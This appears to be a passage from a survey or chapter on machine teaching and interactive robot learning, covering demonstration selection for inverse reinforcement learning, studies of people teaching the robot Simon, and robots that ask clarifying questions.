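A program can be a very good teacher. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies how to select the best set of demonstrations for teaching a reward function, where teaching effort is often measured by the number of examples. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) wrote a teaching program that checks the learner's current policy before picking the next demonstration. In a driving simulator, the learner progressed much faster than with a teacher that didn't pick informative examples.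 But their proof that the method works assumes the teacher knows exactly how the learner learns, which a person rarely does. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that people may find it easier to do a task almost perfectly than to teach it perfectly, because a teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as the task.

### Do people pick good examples?

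In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) asked 24 people to teach the robot Simon simple concepts with coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle on top of any square. The teacher could arrange two shapes and tell Simon whether they made a house, or ask Simon to guess. There were 552 possible arrangements.

When people chose all the examples, only 6 of the 24 taught the concept exactly. As a group, they also overestimated how much Simon had learned, which can lead a teacher to stop too soon. Simon learned more accurately, and from fewer examples, when it could request particular shapes. It kept a list of the rules that fitted the examples so far and looked for an arrangement whose label would rule out about half of those rules.

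Some of the improvement may come from practice or an easier concept, because everyone taught without questions first and each way of teaching was used with a different concept. Even so, the teachers knew exactly what a house was. They had trouble keeping track of which wrong rules still fit their examples, and Simon's list did this automatically.

People may also fail to mention things that seem obvious to them. In the study by Hu and colleagues, one participant realised only when the robot asked that it needed to know what a laptop was for and where people usually kept it. The participant probably wouldn't have mentioned either without being asked. In 2012, while asking a question, the robot Simon showed a valid way of pouring cereal that was unlike any of the participants' demonstrations, probably because it was hard to move the robot's arm into that position by hand.

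An agent can find gaps only among the possibilities it already considers. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a learner that is missing some of the features that matter to the expert. Its "teaching risk" measures how bad a policy can be while still looking optimal to the learner. Like the delivery robot whose candidate policies all ignored wet floors, such a learner has no reason to ask about what it is missing. The paper proposes that the teacher reduce the risk by telling the learner about features it lacks, which works only if the teacher has some idea of what the learner can't distinguish.

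The agent can therefore identify what it doesn't understand and let the person choose how to teach it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learned to carry a mug of coffee while keeping it upright, close to the table and away from people and electronics. The robot either acted out what it thought it should do or explained what it didn't understand, and people then aimed their demonstrations at the problem. People's workload seemed slightly lower when the robot acted out its plan, but the task was so easy that the study could not establish a difference.

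People also care about who is in charge. Cakmak and colleagues tried three versions of Simon that could ask questions. The first asked after every example, and people rated it the easiest to teach, though some disliked the stream of questions or felt they no longer had much of a role. The second asked only when the teacher's examples had become uninformative or when few useful ones were left. The third asked only when the teacher invited questions, and two-thirds of the participants preferred it to the second.

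Participants didn't have to answer Simon's questions, and they ignored some. Simon could request a change to only one of the two shapes at a time, so some of its questions were just steps towards a useful arrangement, and it learned nothing from the answers. Some people noticed this when they asked Simon to guess and it could already answer correctly.

None of the three versions saved significant time overall. Simon learned faster, but people underestimated how much it had learned and kept teaching after it had finished.
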